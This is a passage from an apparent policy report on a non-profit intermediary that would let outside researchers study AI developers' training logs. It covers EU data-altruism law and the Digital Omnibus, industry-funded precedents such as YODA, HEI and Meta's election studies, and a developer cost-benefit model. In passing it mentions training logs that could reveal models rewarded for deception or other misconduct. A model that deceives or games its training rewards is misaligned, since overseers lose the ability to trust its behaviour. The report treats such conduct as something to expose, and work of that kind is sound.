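By May 2025 the Commission had dropped another of these tools, the rulebook for altruism organisations that the DGA required it to write. The reason was low uptake, according to the MLex headline *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake*. CMS had expected the rulebook to cover informed consent and its withdrawal, IT security, interoperability and the prevention of misuse, and the Commission had promised on its page for the EU register to write it in close cooperation with the organisations.

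The Commission's argument had some merit, since the detailed standards would have applied to three organisations at most. But the lack of a rulebook may have helped keep that number low. Anyone who registered was agreeing to meet standards that did not yet exist, and a cautious lawyer could reasonably have advised waiting. Despite the Commission's decision, the official Spanish data portal datos.gob.es still described the rulebook as forthcoming in 2026.

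The loss leaves intermediaries without an official security standard to show developers who are nervous about sharing training logs. But a standard written mainly for health and transport data might have been too weak for reinforcement learning transcripts, and developers would have insisted on their own terms anyway.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws. Its data provisions would reduce five laws to two, the GDPR and the Data Act (a 2023 law on fair access to data and its use). It would repeal the DGA and move what remained of its data altruism rules into a new chapter of the Data Act.

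The governments took most of a year to agree on their position. A draft was ready on 22 June 2026, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus: Council Negotiations Postponed* (2026) by the Czech association AAVIT. The Council adopted its position on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. The governments argued over matters such as cookies, personal data in AI training and trade secrets, which affect far more companies than data altruism does.

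This position is only a mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament and the Commission. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expected Parliament to settle its own position in February 2027. That date now looks optimistic, because in December the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026) that Parliament's negotiations had paused after a split inside its largest political group, the EPP. National leaders had wanted agreement on every pending omnibus package before the end of 2026. The DGA therefore remains in force, and an intermediary applying today would register under it.

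### Old and proposed rules compared

The comparison below uses the Council's draft of 22 June. Governments kept revising the package until October, so the wording of individual articles may have changed since.

| Matter | DGA | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of data altruism | Voluntary sharing by consent or permission, for the general interest, with no reward beyond costs | Same |
| Type of organisation | Non-profit, legally independent of for-profit entities, with functionally separate altruism work | Same |
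| Rulebook and consent form | The Commission must produce both | Removed |
| Registers | One in each member state and one for the EU | One for the EU, kept by the Commission |
| Application | The law lists what applicants must supply, including statutes and sources of income | National authorities write their own forms |
| Time for a decision | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, paused while the authority waits for answers, with one extension of up to 12 weeks |
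| Registration fees | No provision | Allowed, if based on the authority's costs |
| Notice of changes | Within 14 days | Within "a reasonable time" |
| Records of users and annual report | Required | Removed |
| Purpose | Only the objectives that the giver allowed | Same |
| Withdrawal | Tools for "easy withdrawal" | "Electronic means" of withdrawal |
| Security of non-personal data | An appropriate level | No equivalent duty |
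| Unauthorised access to non-personal data | The organisation must tell data holders without delay | Same |
| Foreign governments' demands for data | Limits on compliance | Broadly the same, in the Data Act's Article 32 |
| Breach of the rules | Orders to stop, then loss of the label and removal from the register | Same |

Some of these deletions would change nothing. The form and the rulebook never existed. The draft also lists an "obligation" on member states to have national policies on data altruism among the rules it considers unnecessary, but that obligation is hard to find in the DGA. *Chapter IV*, a guide to the present rules by the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces a recital under which states "should be able to establish" such policies, so they were already free not to.

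Removing Article 20, which requires organisations to keep records of users and produce an annual report, is much more serious. Under the draft, the authority could still demand the information it needed to check compliance, if it gave reasons, but an organisation that didn't have to keep records might have little to hand over.

Under the draft, commercial intermediaries that want the label would have to keep a log of their activity and secure the non-personal data they handle, but altruism organisations would have neither duty. If an altruism organisation held non-personal training logs, their security would therefore depend almost entirely on its contract with the developer.

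Organisations would also no longer have to publish a list of their income sources. A national authority could still ask about income on its own form, but the draft does not require it to ask, or require the organisation to publish the answer.

The Council justifies dropping the rulebook and the consent form partly on the grounds that the European Data Protection Board is writing guidance on scientific research. That guidance concerns personal data, so it will be useful for chatbot conversations and human ratings, but it does not replace a common standard for a company's loss curves or reward records.

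### Changes that would help an intermediary

A few of the proposed changes would make a training-log intermediary easier to run. One would remove the word "easy" from the rule on withdrawal, so an intermediary could more easily defend a contract that lets current projects continue for 90 days after a developer withdraws. This change would not affect people who consent to the use of their personal data, because their right to withdraw comes from the GDPR.

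The draft would also let an American organisation appoint its representative in any member state, not only in one where it offers its services. An intermediary could then choose a country for its authority's expertise or leniency.

Public money might become easier to obtain. The draft's preamble states that governments should be able to financially support altruism organisations that are legally separate from them. It doesn't commit any funding, but a ministry could cite it to defend a grant. An intermediary that wants to depend less on developers needs other sources of income such as this.

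The rules for commercial intermediaries would become voluntary, so an intermediary that let developers sell access to their logs could avoid the neutrality rules by not registering as a commercial service. This would remove a legal risk for the intermediary, but researchers would lose a guarantee of fair access.

The changes to the GDPR may have the largest practical effect. Under the October position, as Cornelißen explains it, data in which codes replace names would not count as personal data for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If a developer replaced the names in its transcripts with codes and kept the key, the intermediary and its researchers might be able to treat the transcripts as non-personal data. The data would become personal again if anyone passed it to someone who could identify the people.

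Even without names, transcripts can contain details that identify a user. They would also remain personal data for the developer, which would need a legal ground for handing them over. It is unclear whether "permission" can cover data that is personal for the developer but not for the recipient. Another proposed article would let companies rely on legitimate interests when they process personal data to develop or operate AI, but an outside study of old training logs may not count as developing or operating AI.

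Registration is also likely to take longer for an organisation with an unusual purpose. The draft allows an extra 12 weeks when a service is complex or novel, and an archive of AI training logs would be both. The decision could take 24 weeks, plus any time the authority spent waiting for answers.

### For and against simplification

The small number of organisations alone makes a strong case for simplification. The 27 EU countries have little reason to keep separate registers of four organisations, and a single EU register would still give the public the information it needs. The Council argues more broadly that overlapping laws cost companies and authorities money without protecting anyone better, and it insists that the package keeps existing standards of protection.

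Business groups are not satisfied either. AAVIT and DIGITALEUROPE, a European technology association, welcomed the delay in June, but Nordic business organisations have since proposed seven amendments to simplify the rules further.

EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, takes the opposite view. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published in March, welcomed signs that governments were dropping some of the worst proposals, but concluded that the safest course was to reject the package entirely. EDRi is concerned that legislators are weakening people's fundamental rights in the name of simplicity. Its argument is about the Omnibus as a whole, whose changes to the GDPR and cookie rules affect far more people than those in the data altruism chapter.

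Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, accepts that a few of the Commission's provisions do simplify the rules, but argues that a larger number would defeat the legislators' own aims. Berjon reasons that people and companies invest and trade where they can rely on the rules, so weakening the rules can reduce the activity it was meant to encourage. The same applies to the data altruism label, which exists to create trust and will create less if nobody has to record what a labelled organisation does with the data.

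On data altruism, the supporters are right about most points, but the critics are right about Article 20. Keeping a list of users is not much work for an organisation with a dozen research projects, and without that list nobody can check whether it treats applicants fairly. Legislators could exempt very small charities if they are worried about them. The draft already makes a similar exception for micro and small commercial intermediaries, which would not have to separate their additional services from their main one.

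### A few large donors

The register's poor record is weaker evidence against a training-log intermediary than it appears. A service like Elec-tariffs.ie has to reach thousands of households and earn the trust of people who will never read its statutes. A training-log intermediary would need to persuade perhaps five companies, whose lawyers and security engineers could inspect it themselves. Low public awareness of the label must hurt any organisation that collects data from individuals, but it would hardly matter for this kind of intermediary.

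For the same reason, the label would do little to persuade a developer. Spain's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation says in its *National Public Register of Recognised Data Altruism Organisations* that the requirements aim to protect the rights and interests of data subjects. A company worried about its scoring program wants to know who can open the files and what happens if they leak. Registration provides little detail on either point, and would provide even less under the draft.

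The label might matter more to researchers and the public, who have reason to distrust any organisation that depends on developers' donations. A national authority would at least have confirmed that the intermediary is a non-profit and that no company legally controls it. Without Article 20, however, they could learn the organisation's legal form from the label but very little about its conduct.

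Founders could therefore begin with an ordinary non-profit and register later if a public funder or a developer asked for it. In either case, they should copy the useful parts of the DGA into their statutes and contracts in full, instead of referring to articles that legislators may soon repeal. The useful parts include the duties to keep records of users, produce an annual report, disclose income and secure non-personal data. Founders should also copy the passage in recital 46 that lets a developer give permission for purposes nobody has yet thought of, because repealing the DGA would remove its recitals too.

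The record gives more reason for caution about collecting data from chatbot users. Legislators designed the label to help organisations find large numbers of willing individuals, but after more than two years only a handful of organisations had registered. A first project that uses only non-personal logs would need nothing from individuals, but it would still need a company to donate records that might embarrass it. Neither Elec-tariffs.ie nor DATALOG shows how to get a company to do that.

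## Industry-funded intermediaries in medicine, air pollution research and social media

Some companies have paid for independent research on their own products, or supplied sensitive data for it, knowing that the findings might hurt them. Johnson & Johnson lets a group at Yale University decide who can study its clinical trial data. Since 1980, motor manufacturers have helped to fund research on how exhaust fumes harm people. Facebook, now Meta, has twice opened some of its data to academics, with worse results. None of these arrangements relied on the EU's data altruism rules, but they provide better evidence than the EU register about why companies join such arrangements and stay in them.

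### Clinical trials at Yale

The Yale Open Data Access (YODA) Project began with a dispute over one product. In 2011 the medical device company Medtronic faced accusations that researchers it paid had understated the harms of rhBMP-2, a protein surgeons use to fuse bones in the spine. Medtronic agreed to hand over patient-level data from every trial of the product, published or not, and YODA arranged for two independent teams to analyse it. One team concluded in 2013 that the product had no proven advantage over a bone graft and might cause important harms.

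YODA then offered the data to anyone with a suitable proposal, but only four teams applied. All four got access and two finished their work. Medtronic ended the arrangement in 2015, after more than a year without a new request.

Johnson & Johnson joined in 2014 with a much broader commitment, covering nearly all its drug trials except the earliest phase. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) reports that the company wanted an independent organisation to help it comply with principles on sharing trial data. Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues (2018), in *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with clinical trial data sharing*, describe how the process works:

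1. A researcher submits a proposal, which YODA will publish if it grants access.
2. The company checks whether the data exists, whether it can remove identifying details, and whether its own staff are already doing a similar analysis. It does not learn who sent the proposal.
3. YODA's reviewers judge the scientific merit, also without knowing the researcher's name or funding.
4. YODA makes the final decision and publishes the reviews, including the company's.
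5. The researcher signs a one-year, renewable agreement that forbids using the data for lawsuits or commercial purposes.
6. The researcher normally works on a secure platform that does not allow downloads, and must report the results even if no journal publishes them.

Johnson & Johnson pays for all of this, and researchers pay nothing. The anonymous check improves on the procedure proposed earlier for training logs, in which the developer sees each applicant's name to point out undeclared ties. YODA's experience suggests that a company can do its technical check without knowing the applicant's name, and an intermediary could look into conflicts of interest separately.

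By August 2018 YODA had received 100 requests for Johnson & Johnson's data. It had approved 90 and rejected none, although it had sent 36 back for revision. Johnson & Johnson's *Ten years of YODA* (2024) reports 433 approved proposals, about 43 a year, and 154 resulting publications. In January 2026 Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)* reported more than 500 available trials.

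A company that cannot refuse requests for data can still limit which data are available. By 2018, researchers had asked about 207 Johnson & Johnson trials, of which 83 were unavailable. Of these, 26 were still running or had ended less than 18 months before, 25 were outside the agreed scope, 17 concerned products that regulators had not yet approved, and 11 needed the agreement of a business partner who had not given it. An AI developer would have similar influence when it chose which training runs to donate.

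Users also found the secure platform hard to learn. It sometimes crashed and lost their work, and they had difficulty combining its data with data from trials elsewhere. Of the 82 projects that had obtained access by 2018, 11 had led to a publication and researchers had abandoned 19 because they lacked time or the statistical skill to work on the platform.

YODA's contribution to medical knowledge is harder to judge. *Metrics of Primary and Secondary Publications of Clinical Trials With Data Shared*, by Taherifard, Hakimian and colleagues, found 1,699 further papers that used patient data from 294 of the shared trials. The original investigators wrote 69% of them, which leaves about 530 by other people. Taherifard and colleagues credit YODA with fostering "substantial scholarship", but Johnson & Johnson counts only 154 papers from YODA requests, so most of those 530 probably used data obtained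 some other way. Johnson & Johnson employees co-wrote both this study and the account by Ross and colleagues, so neither is an outside evaluation.

### Air pollution and the car makers

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a non-profit in Boston, in 1980 to study the effects of vehicle emissions. The EPA was regulating those emissions, and the two sides often disagreed about the science. *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review that Congress requested from its auditors, the GAO, examines whether the institute had reduced "adversarial disputes" over data. Manufacturers could not avoid regulation, so they had a reason to pay for evidence that both sides would accept.

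HEI mostly commissions new research and does not manage access to company data. Its sponsors help set the priorities for each five-year plan, according to a description reproduced on HigherGov, a website that tracks US government awards. A committee of outside experts then selects the studies, a different committee reviews the results, and HEI publishes a report on every study it funds.

The manufacturers presumably dislike some of the findings they help to fund, because those findings can support rules that cost them money. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes a partly industry-funded study which found that national limits on tailpipe emissions have probably reduced harm to newborn babies.

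HEI's best-known project is also the most relevant to training logs. The Harvard Six Cities Study and a study by the American Cancer Society had linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates, and the EPA based new standards on these studies in 1997. Industry groups and members of Congress doubted the results, but the Harvard researchers would not release the health records of their 8,111 participants, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*. *Retrospective Data Quality Audits of the Harvard Six Cities* (Hoover, Foliart and colleagues, 2003) reports that the original investigators "eventually agreed" to an independent reanalysis.

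The Health Effects Institute (HEI) gave the reanalysis to a new team under Daniel Krewski. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* describes how the team first audited a sample of the original records and recalculated the published results. The team then tested whether the results held up under different statistical models. In July 2000 it confirmed the original findings without exposing the participants' records.

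The reanalysis of the Six Cities research is a good precedent for letting a second team check confidential evidence, which outsiders could not do with the material Anthropic redacted from METR's report. It is a poor precedent for persuading a company to open its files, because a university and a charity held the data and industry was demanding access. Even after the reanalysis, critics in Congress and later at the EPA attacked the research as "secret science" because the public still could not see the records.

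The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Sponsors* describes its funding as typically balanced between the EPA and industry, but the balance has slipped.

| Year to 30 June | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA grant for air pollution research | $4.3 million | $2.2 million |
| EPA contracts for energy research | $2.4 million | $5.1 million |
| Industry contributions | $5.3 million | $5.3 million |
| Total revenue | $13.0 million | $13.3 million |
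| Total spending | $15.2 million | $15.7 million |

Assuming all the industry money went to the air pollution programme, the EPA's share of that programme's funding fell from 45% to 30% in one year. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported in July that the EPA was closing its Office of Research and Development, one of the official sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). That September, another EPA office awarded HEI $15 million over five years, or $3 million a year. The previous figure was higher, at about $5 million a year under the $25 million grant for 2015 to 2020 described in EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018).

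Public funding has made HEI less dependent on manufacturers but more exposed to changes of government. Industry funding has been steadier, perhaps because HEI has 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors and no single one could do much damage by leaving.

### Social Science One

Social Science One began in 2018, soon after news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Its founders, the academics Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, wanted to let researchers study Facebook's effect on elections without depending on Facebook's money. Charitable foundations funded the project, Facebook supplied the data, and Social Science One took applications from researchers. Its *Request for Proposals* promised that Facebook would have "no right to pre-publication review of academic results".

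These were good terms, but Facebook still controlled when the data arrived. Poynter (2019) reported that researchers received the first large set of links after an unexpected delay of almost a year. King and Persily later announced the full release, which contained more than 10 trillion numbers about 38 million web links. It showed what kinds of people had viewed, shared or reacted to each link, in totals for large groups rather than individuals.

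On 10 September 2021 Facebook told the researchers that it had accidentally left about half of its American users out of the data. The missing users were probably less politically polarised than the rest. Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, quoting the Washington Post, reported that the company apologised to about three dozen researchers on a monthly call, and that the error affected an unknown number of papers. Allen had published a research note on bias in the dataset only weeks earlier and had to write an addendum.

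Some researchers had lost months of work. The Independent quoted one of them, Cody Buntain, who said that the group "should have demanded more effort to show validity in the data".

An outside researcher, the Italian academic Fabio Giglietto, found the error when he noticed that the dataset did not match figures in a report Facebook had published. METR's researchers used the same kind of check at OpenAI when they compared transcripts with the agents' messages.

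A privacy rule caused another fault in the dataset. Facebook included a link only if people had shared it publicly at least 100 times. If a change to Facebook's news feed cut sharing by a fifth, a link that would have had 120 public shares would get 96 and be left out. A researcher who counted links might conclude that people had lost interest in the subject. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold*, an analysis of 46 countries from 2017 to 2021, shows that very different countries had almost identical trends in the data, and attributes this to changes in Facebook's feed combined with the threshold.

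An intermediary for training logs could make the same mistake. For example, if it released data only on types of misconduct that appeared in at least 100 transcripts, a model would look better behaved in a shorter training run than in a longer one.

Researchers can still apply for the link data, but Meta's *Policy guide* tells them to submit any link identifiers for review before publishing them. This rule covers supporting materials, not a paper's conclusions, but it gives Meta some control over the materials others need to repeat the work.

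### Meta and the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta started a more ambitious project with academics who already had links to Social Science One, to study how Facebook and Instagram affected Americans during that year's presidential election. Some volunteers stopped using the platforms for a while, and others saw posts in chronological order instead of the order chosen by Meta's algorithm. The researchers planned 17 papers, and the first four came out in July 2023.

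Meta paid for the 2020 US election studies, but the outside academics took no money from it for their work. They appointed Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison to observe the project. He attended 350 online meetings, conducted 41 interviews and spent more than 500 hours observing. *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) contains Wagner's explanation of how Meta and the academics divided control.

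The academics decided how to design the studies, which methods to use and how to interpret the results. They did not have the raw data. Meta's researchers ran the analyses while the academics checked the code and sometimes watched on a shared screen. Meta could refuse anything it thought would endanger users' privacy or break the law, and it did not let the academics invent and test new platform features.

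Wagner judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but said it should not be a model for others, because the academics had "independence by permission from Meta". Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) claimed the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". They had a great deal of freedom within the limits Meta set, but those limits affected what they could find out.

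Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. One team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta declined. After a journal accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said the team could have used network data after all, because another team on the project had some. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Researchers cannot request records they do not know exist, so an intermediary's catalogue of logs may matter as much as its rules on refusals.

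Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers expected the experiments to show small effects and recommended finishing them first. There were innocent reasons to do so, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in a leading journal. But the early headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for political division, and the remaining papers, which could complicate that conclusion, would not appear for years. One of them, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), appeared as a working paper in May 2025.

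One of the 2023 papers compared Meta's usual algorithm with a chronological feed and found that the algorithm showed people less news from untrustworthy sources. Critics later pointed out that Meta had used a temporary, stricter algorithm for part of the study, as Courthouse News reported in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. The experiment may therefore have measured an emergency setting instead of the normal one. Similarly, someone who studied training transcripts without the configuration files might not know that the developer had changed the scoring program halfway through training.

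In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the academics involved, deny that Meta controlled how they coded their variables, but agree that companies have too much power over access to data. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* counters that outsiders cannot properly replicate or review research that depends on a platform's own categories and classifiers. The critics have the better argument on replication, even if the academics' decisions were all sound.

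Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) object in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta's internal research on the benefits of Facebook used much looser statistical standards than one of the election studies. That study estimated that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. If there were no real effect, the chance of a result at least that large was 1.5%. This would normally count as significant, but it no longer did after the study's researchers corrected for testing many outcomes at once. The objection is fair, but it is a stronger criticism of the internal research than of the election study, because correcting for many tests is good practice.

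Meta had no comparable partnership for the 2024 election, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*. Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the 2020 project, has since promoted experiments that do not need a platform's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (Tucker and Allen, 2025) discusses one in which researchers reordered people's feeds themselves. Nobody outside an AI developer can do the equivalent with the logs of a finished training run.

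### Researchers with ties to industry

Even an honest arrangement can favour a company if the same few researchers keep benefiting from it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examines 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. It looks for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft.

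They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed one. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules should have required them to disclose. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of industry support. Papers with ties were more common in research on people who share misinformation and less common in research on how the platforms work.

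The definition is broad, since it includes a paper about Facebook if one author had recently written something with a Microsoft employee. The study also cannot show that companies caused the difference in topics. Researchers who were already interested in users' behaviour may have found it easier to get funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection", in which a company supports honest scientists whose questions happen to suit it, without otherwise interfering in their work.

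The most useful finding for an intermediary came from comparing journal editors' CVs with public records, which showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. An intermediary that relied on applicants' declarations, or on a search of published papers, would miss most conflicts of interest. It should ask developers for a list of everyone they have paid and check its applicants and reviewers against it.

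### The four cases compared

| | YODA and Johnson & Johnson | Health Effects Institute | Social Science One | 2020 election studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What brought the company in | Principles on sharing trial data | Regulation of emissions | The Cambridge Analytica scandal | Concern about elections, and a wish for credible research |
| Who paid | The company | The EPA and manufacturers | Foundations, while Facebook prepared the data | Meta |
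| Could the company refuse a request? | No, but it had a say in which trials were in scope | No, experts choose the studies | It controlled the contents and timing of the data | Yes, on privacy or legal grounds |
| Did a public body share the cost? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Could outsiders check the data? | Partly, against trial registers and study reports | Yes, in the reanalysis | Barely | Only through code checks and Meta's staff |
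| Did access outlast the first pressure? | Yes, since 2014 | Yes, since 1980 | Partly, under Meta's rules | No |

The two arrangements that have lasted are the ones in which companies gave up control over decisions about individual projects. Four cases are too few to show that independence makes access last, and the cause could run the other way. A company may find it easy to give up control when the data cannot hurt it much.

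Whether the pressure on companies is permanent or temporary probably matters more. Drug companies and car makers need regulators' approval for every new product, so they have a permanent interest in looking trustworthy. Facebook was reacting to a scandal and an election, and its interest faded once they had passed. AI developers' invitations after the Hugging Face attack look more like Facebook's reaction. A law that made outside scrutiny a condition of releasing a model could give AI developers a more permanent interest, like that of the drug companies. Vetted access under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act is an attempt to put social media companies under a similar permanent obligation.

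Public money does not seem essential, because YODA has lasted more than a decade without any. It may matter more for a body that chooses research questions, as HEI does, than for one that only decides on applications.

Medtronic's data-sharing arrangement is the best precedent for a first project on training logs, although it did not last. The company was under suspicion and gave independent teams all its evidence on one product, including unpublished trials, and one team reached an unwelcome conclusion. An AI developer could do the same for one training run after a serious incident. Few requests for Medtronic's data came later, which is a reason not to build an expensive permanent archive before anyone knows how many researchers would use it.

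### Where training logs differ

Training logs are worth much more to competitors than most of the data in these cases. By the time Johnson & Johnson shares data from a trial, regulators have usually approved the drug and patents protect it, so a rival that studies the data still cannot legally sell a copy. An AI developer relies mainly on secrecy to protect its scoring programs and training tasks, and a rival that saw them could start using them within days.

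An 18-month delay, like YODA's, would reduce this risk because training methods go out of date. But the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Researchers could still learn how misconduct arises in training, though it would be too late to do much to protect the people who had used that model.

The security risk also differs. If someone stole Johnson & Johnson's trial records, the theft would mainly harm patients the thief managed to identify. A stolen checkpoint would give the thief the model itself. YODA sent Medtronic's data to approved researchers as files and asked for a certificate once they had destroyed the files. No sensible developer would accept that for checkpoints, and even YODA's secure platform might need stronger defences against governments and professional hackers.

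Drug trials also leave several records outside the company. Researchers register a trial publicly, hospitals keep patients' notes, and regulators examine the results before approving the drug. A company that altered its data would risk contradicting one of these records. Training logs are more like Facebook's data, because one company produces and stores everything. An intermediary for training logs would therefore have a much greater need than YODA for commitments that the developer made during training, such as the daily hashes described earlier.

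Speed is another difficulty. The reanalysis of the air pollution studies came out three years after the EPA adopted its standards, and the first election papers appeared more than two and a half years after the election. The late air pollution results were still useful because the health effects of pollution change little over decades. Frontier developers, however, release new models within months, so an intermediary would have to approve projects in weeks and let researchers publish early results. That would leave less time for the careful review that gave HEI its reputation.

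Privacy is the only respect in which training logs could be easier to share than trial records or Facebook data. Those records are about people, and Meta could cite privacy to refuse a request. A reinforcement learning run on machine-written tasks may contain almost no personal data. A developer that donated only such runs could still object that granting a request would expose its trade secrets or weaken its security, but it would have to defend that objection on its merits.

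## Whether an AI developer would pay

A developer may legally pay for an intermediary that gives outsiders access to its training logs. The European Union's Data Governance Act (DGA) limits what a company can receive for its data, but not what it can donate. Whether a developer would want to pay is less clear. Developers probably have more to fear from what researchers might find than from the cost, since Anthropic alone expects to spend far more on outside evaluation than such a body would need.

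### Rewards and donations

The definition of data altruism rules out "seeking or receiving a reward" beyond compensation for the giver's costs. The DGA does not define a reward or specify who must provide it, so a benefit from a regulator could count as well as a payment from the intermediary. Because the definition covers "seeking" a reward, a developer that demanded a benefit in return for its logs would fail the test even if nobody granted it.

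Article 6 of the DGA lists the costs that public bodies may recover when they charge for re-use of their data, including the costs of copying it, clearing rights, anonymising it and maintaining a secure environment. The list does not bind companies, but an authority could reasonably apply it to them. A developer could then recover the wages of engineers who removed names from transcripts, but not the commercial value of its scoring program.

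A developer's donation of money is a problem only if the developer gets something in return. Suppose a developer gives the intermediary its logs and $2 million, and the intermediary gives it a private study worth $3 million. The $1 million difference looks like a reward for the logs. If the developer had paid the full $3 million under a separate contract, the study would be an ordinary purchase, though it would be bad for the intermediary's independence.

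Regulatory credit may or may not count as a reward. If a regulator skips one of its own tests because of a published study of the logs, the developer gains, but this is probably not a reward, because any company with good public evidence would gain in the same way. A promise to cut fines by 20% for every company that donates logs probably would be a reward. The AI Act creates a case in between, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under a code of practice when it sets a fine. If a future code included a commitment to donate logs, a donor might pay a smaller fine without having bargained for it.

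The Council of the EU's June 2026 draft suggests, by analogy, that a developer could enjoy good publicity for donating data but could not charge a margin. Under the draft's rules for public emergencies, companies must supply certain data free of charge but can ask for public acknowledgement. For data that helps with recovery afterwards, they can claim their costs and "a reasonable margin". The drafters evidently thought that public thanks were compatible with giving data away, and that a profit had to be provided for separately.

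Legal protection could cover a cost or be a reward, depending on what it protects against. A rule that stopped plaintiffs from using donated logs in court would mostly remove a risk that the donation created, which is close to covering a cost. Immunity for harm the model had already caused would be worth much more, and would be a reward.

A developer that received a reward for sharing data would not break the DGA, but the sharing would fall outside the definition of data altruism. A registered organisation would have to keep the deal separate from its altruism work. An unregistered non-profit could accept the same deal without having to separate it from other work.

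### The developer's decision

A developer acting in its own interest would join if:

*C* + *pL* + *qF* < *T* + *R* + *U*

- *C* is its share of the intermediary's operating cost, plus its own staff's time.
- *p* is the extra chance of a leak, and *L* is the loss if one happens.
- *q* is the chance of a damaging finding that would otherwise have stayed secret, and *F* is the loss it would cause.
- *T* is the gain in trust among customers, recruits and investors.
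- *R* is the saving in regulatory and liability costs.
- *U* is the value to the developer of the research itself.

Whether joining is worth paying for depends only on the changes it causes. If journalists or a court would have uncovered a problem anyway, the intermediary did not cause the resulting loss.

The figures here are illustrative, because nobody has measured these terms for training logs. In this example, an intermediary has a budget of $20 million a year, somewhat more than the Health Effects Institute spends. Five developers each contribute $4 million and spend another $1 million preparing logs, so *C* is $5 million. The chance of a leak rises by one percentage point, and a leak would cost $400 million, so the expected loss is $4 million. A damaging finding has a 10% chance and would cost $150 million, which adds an expected $15 million. These costs total $24 million for each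 developer. The developer gains $6 million in trust, $8 million in regulatory and liability savings and $4 million in useful research, which leaves it $6 million worse off, so it declines.

| Change to the example | Costs ($m) | Gains ($m) | Result ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 18 | −6 |
| A public funder pays the intermediary's whole budget | 20 | 18 | −2 |
| The logs stay on the developer's machines, which halves the risk of a leak | 22 | 18 | −4 |
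| The developer also deposits checkpoints, and a leak would cost $5 billion | 70 | 18 | −52 |
| The chance of a damaging finding falls from 10% to 5% | 16.5 | 18 | +1.5 |
| Large customers demand outside review, which adds $10 million in trust | 24 | 28 | +4 |
| Joining satisfies a legal duty that would otherwise cost $30 million | 24 | 40 | +16 |

The operating cost hardly matters in this example, because the developer would not join even if the intermediary were free. A modest reduction in the expected loss from findings would change that decision. Depositing checkpoints would outweigh every other term, which supports the earlier suggestion that researchers should query them remotely.

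Two measures would give a careful developer something to gain from donating its logs, without forcing it to donate. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write auditing requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence, and require frontier companies that sell to them to have explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer might then offer a lower premium to a developer that let researchers study its logs.

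The model also predicts which developers would volunteer. A developer that puts the chance of a damaging finding at 2% expects to lose $3 million from findings but gain $6 million overall. One that puts the chance at 30% expects to lose $45 million from findings and would not volunteer. A voluntary archive would therefore tend to collect logs from the developers that consider a damaging finding least likely, and researchers could not treat those logs as typical of the industry.

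### Why silence might look suspicious

In well-known papers published separately in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that disclosures by good companies put pressure on the rest. In their models, a seller knows the quality of its product and can prove it at no cost. It may stay silent, but it cannot lie. Buyers know this, so they assume that a silent seller has something to hide.

Suppose five developers' training practices deserve safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. If nobody discloses, the public assumes that each deserves the average, 50. The developers with 90 and 70 therefore gain by proving their scores. Once they do, the average of the silent developers falls to 30, so the developer with 50 discloses too. The average then falls to 20, so the developer with 30 discloses. Only the developer with 10 is still silent, and the public can infer that its score is the lowest.

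The argument is weaker when disclosure is costly, as Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983. If disclosing costs the equivalent of 25 points, the developer with 90 still discloses, and then so does the one with 70. The remaining three average 30, so the developer with 50 would gain only 20 points by disclosing. It stays silent, as do the two below it, and the public cannot tell the three apart.

Training logs fit the assumptions badly in other ways too:

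- *Proof.* A developer can donate its cleanest run, and outsiders have no reliable way to find the others. Daily hashes would help, but only for runs the developer admits to.
- *Knowledge.* Nobody at the company may have read more than a tiny fraction of its transcripts. A silent developer may not know what its logs contain, and it has less reason to look if it might have to publish the answer.
- *A common measure.* If one developer's logs show that it rewarded deception in 3% of attempts, readers cannot tell whether this is good or bad until others publish. The first to disclose may look worst simply because it is the only one with a number.
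- *Suspicious buyers.* Most customers do not know that training logs exist. They are unlikely to punish a company for withholding them, particularly while its competitors do the same.

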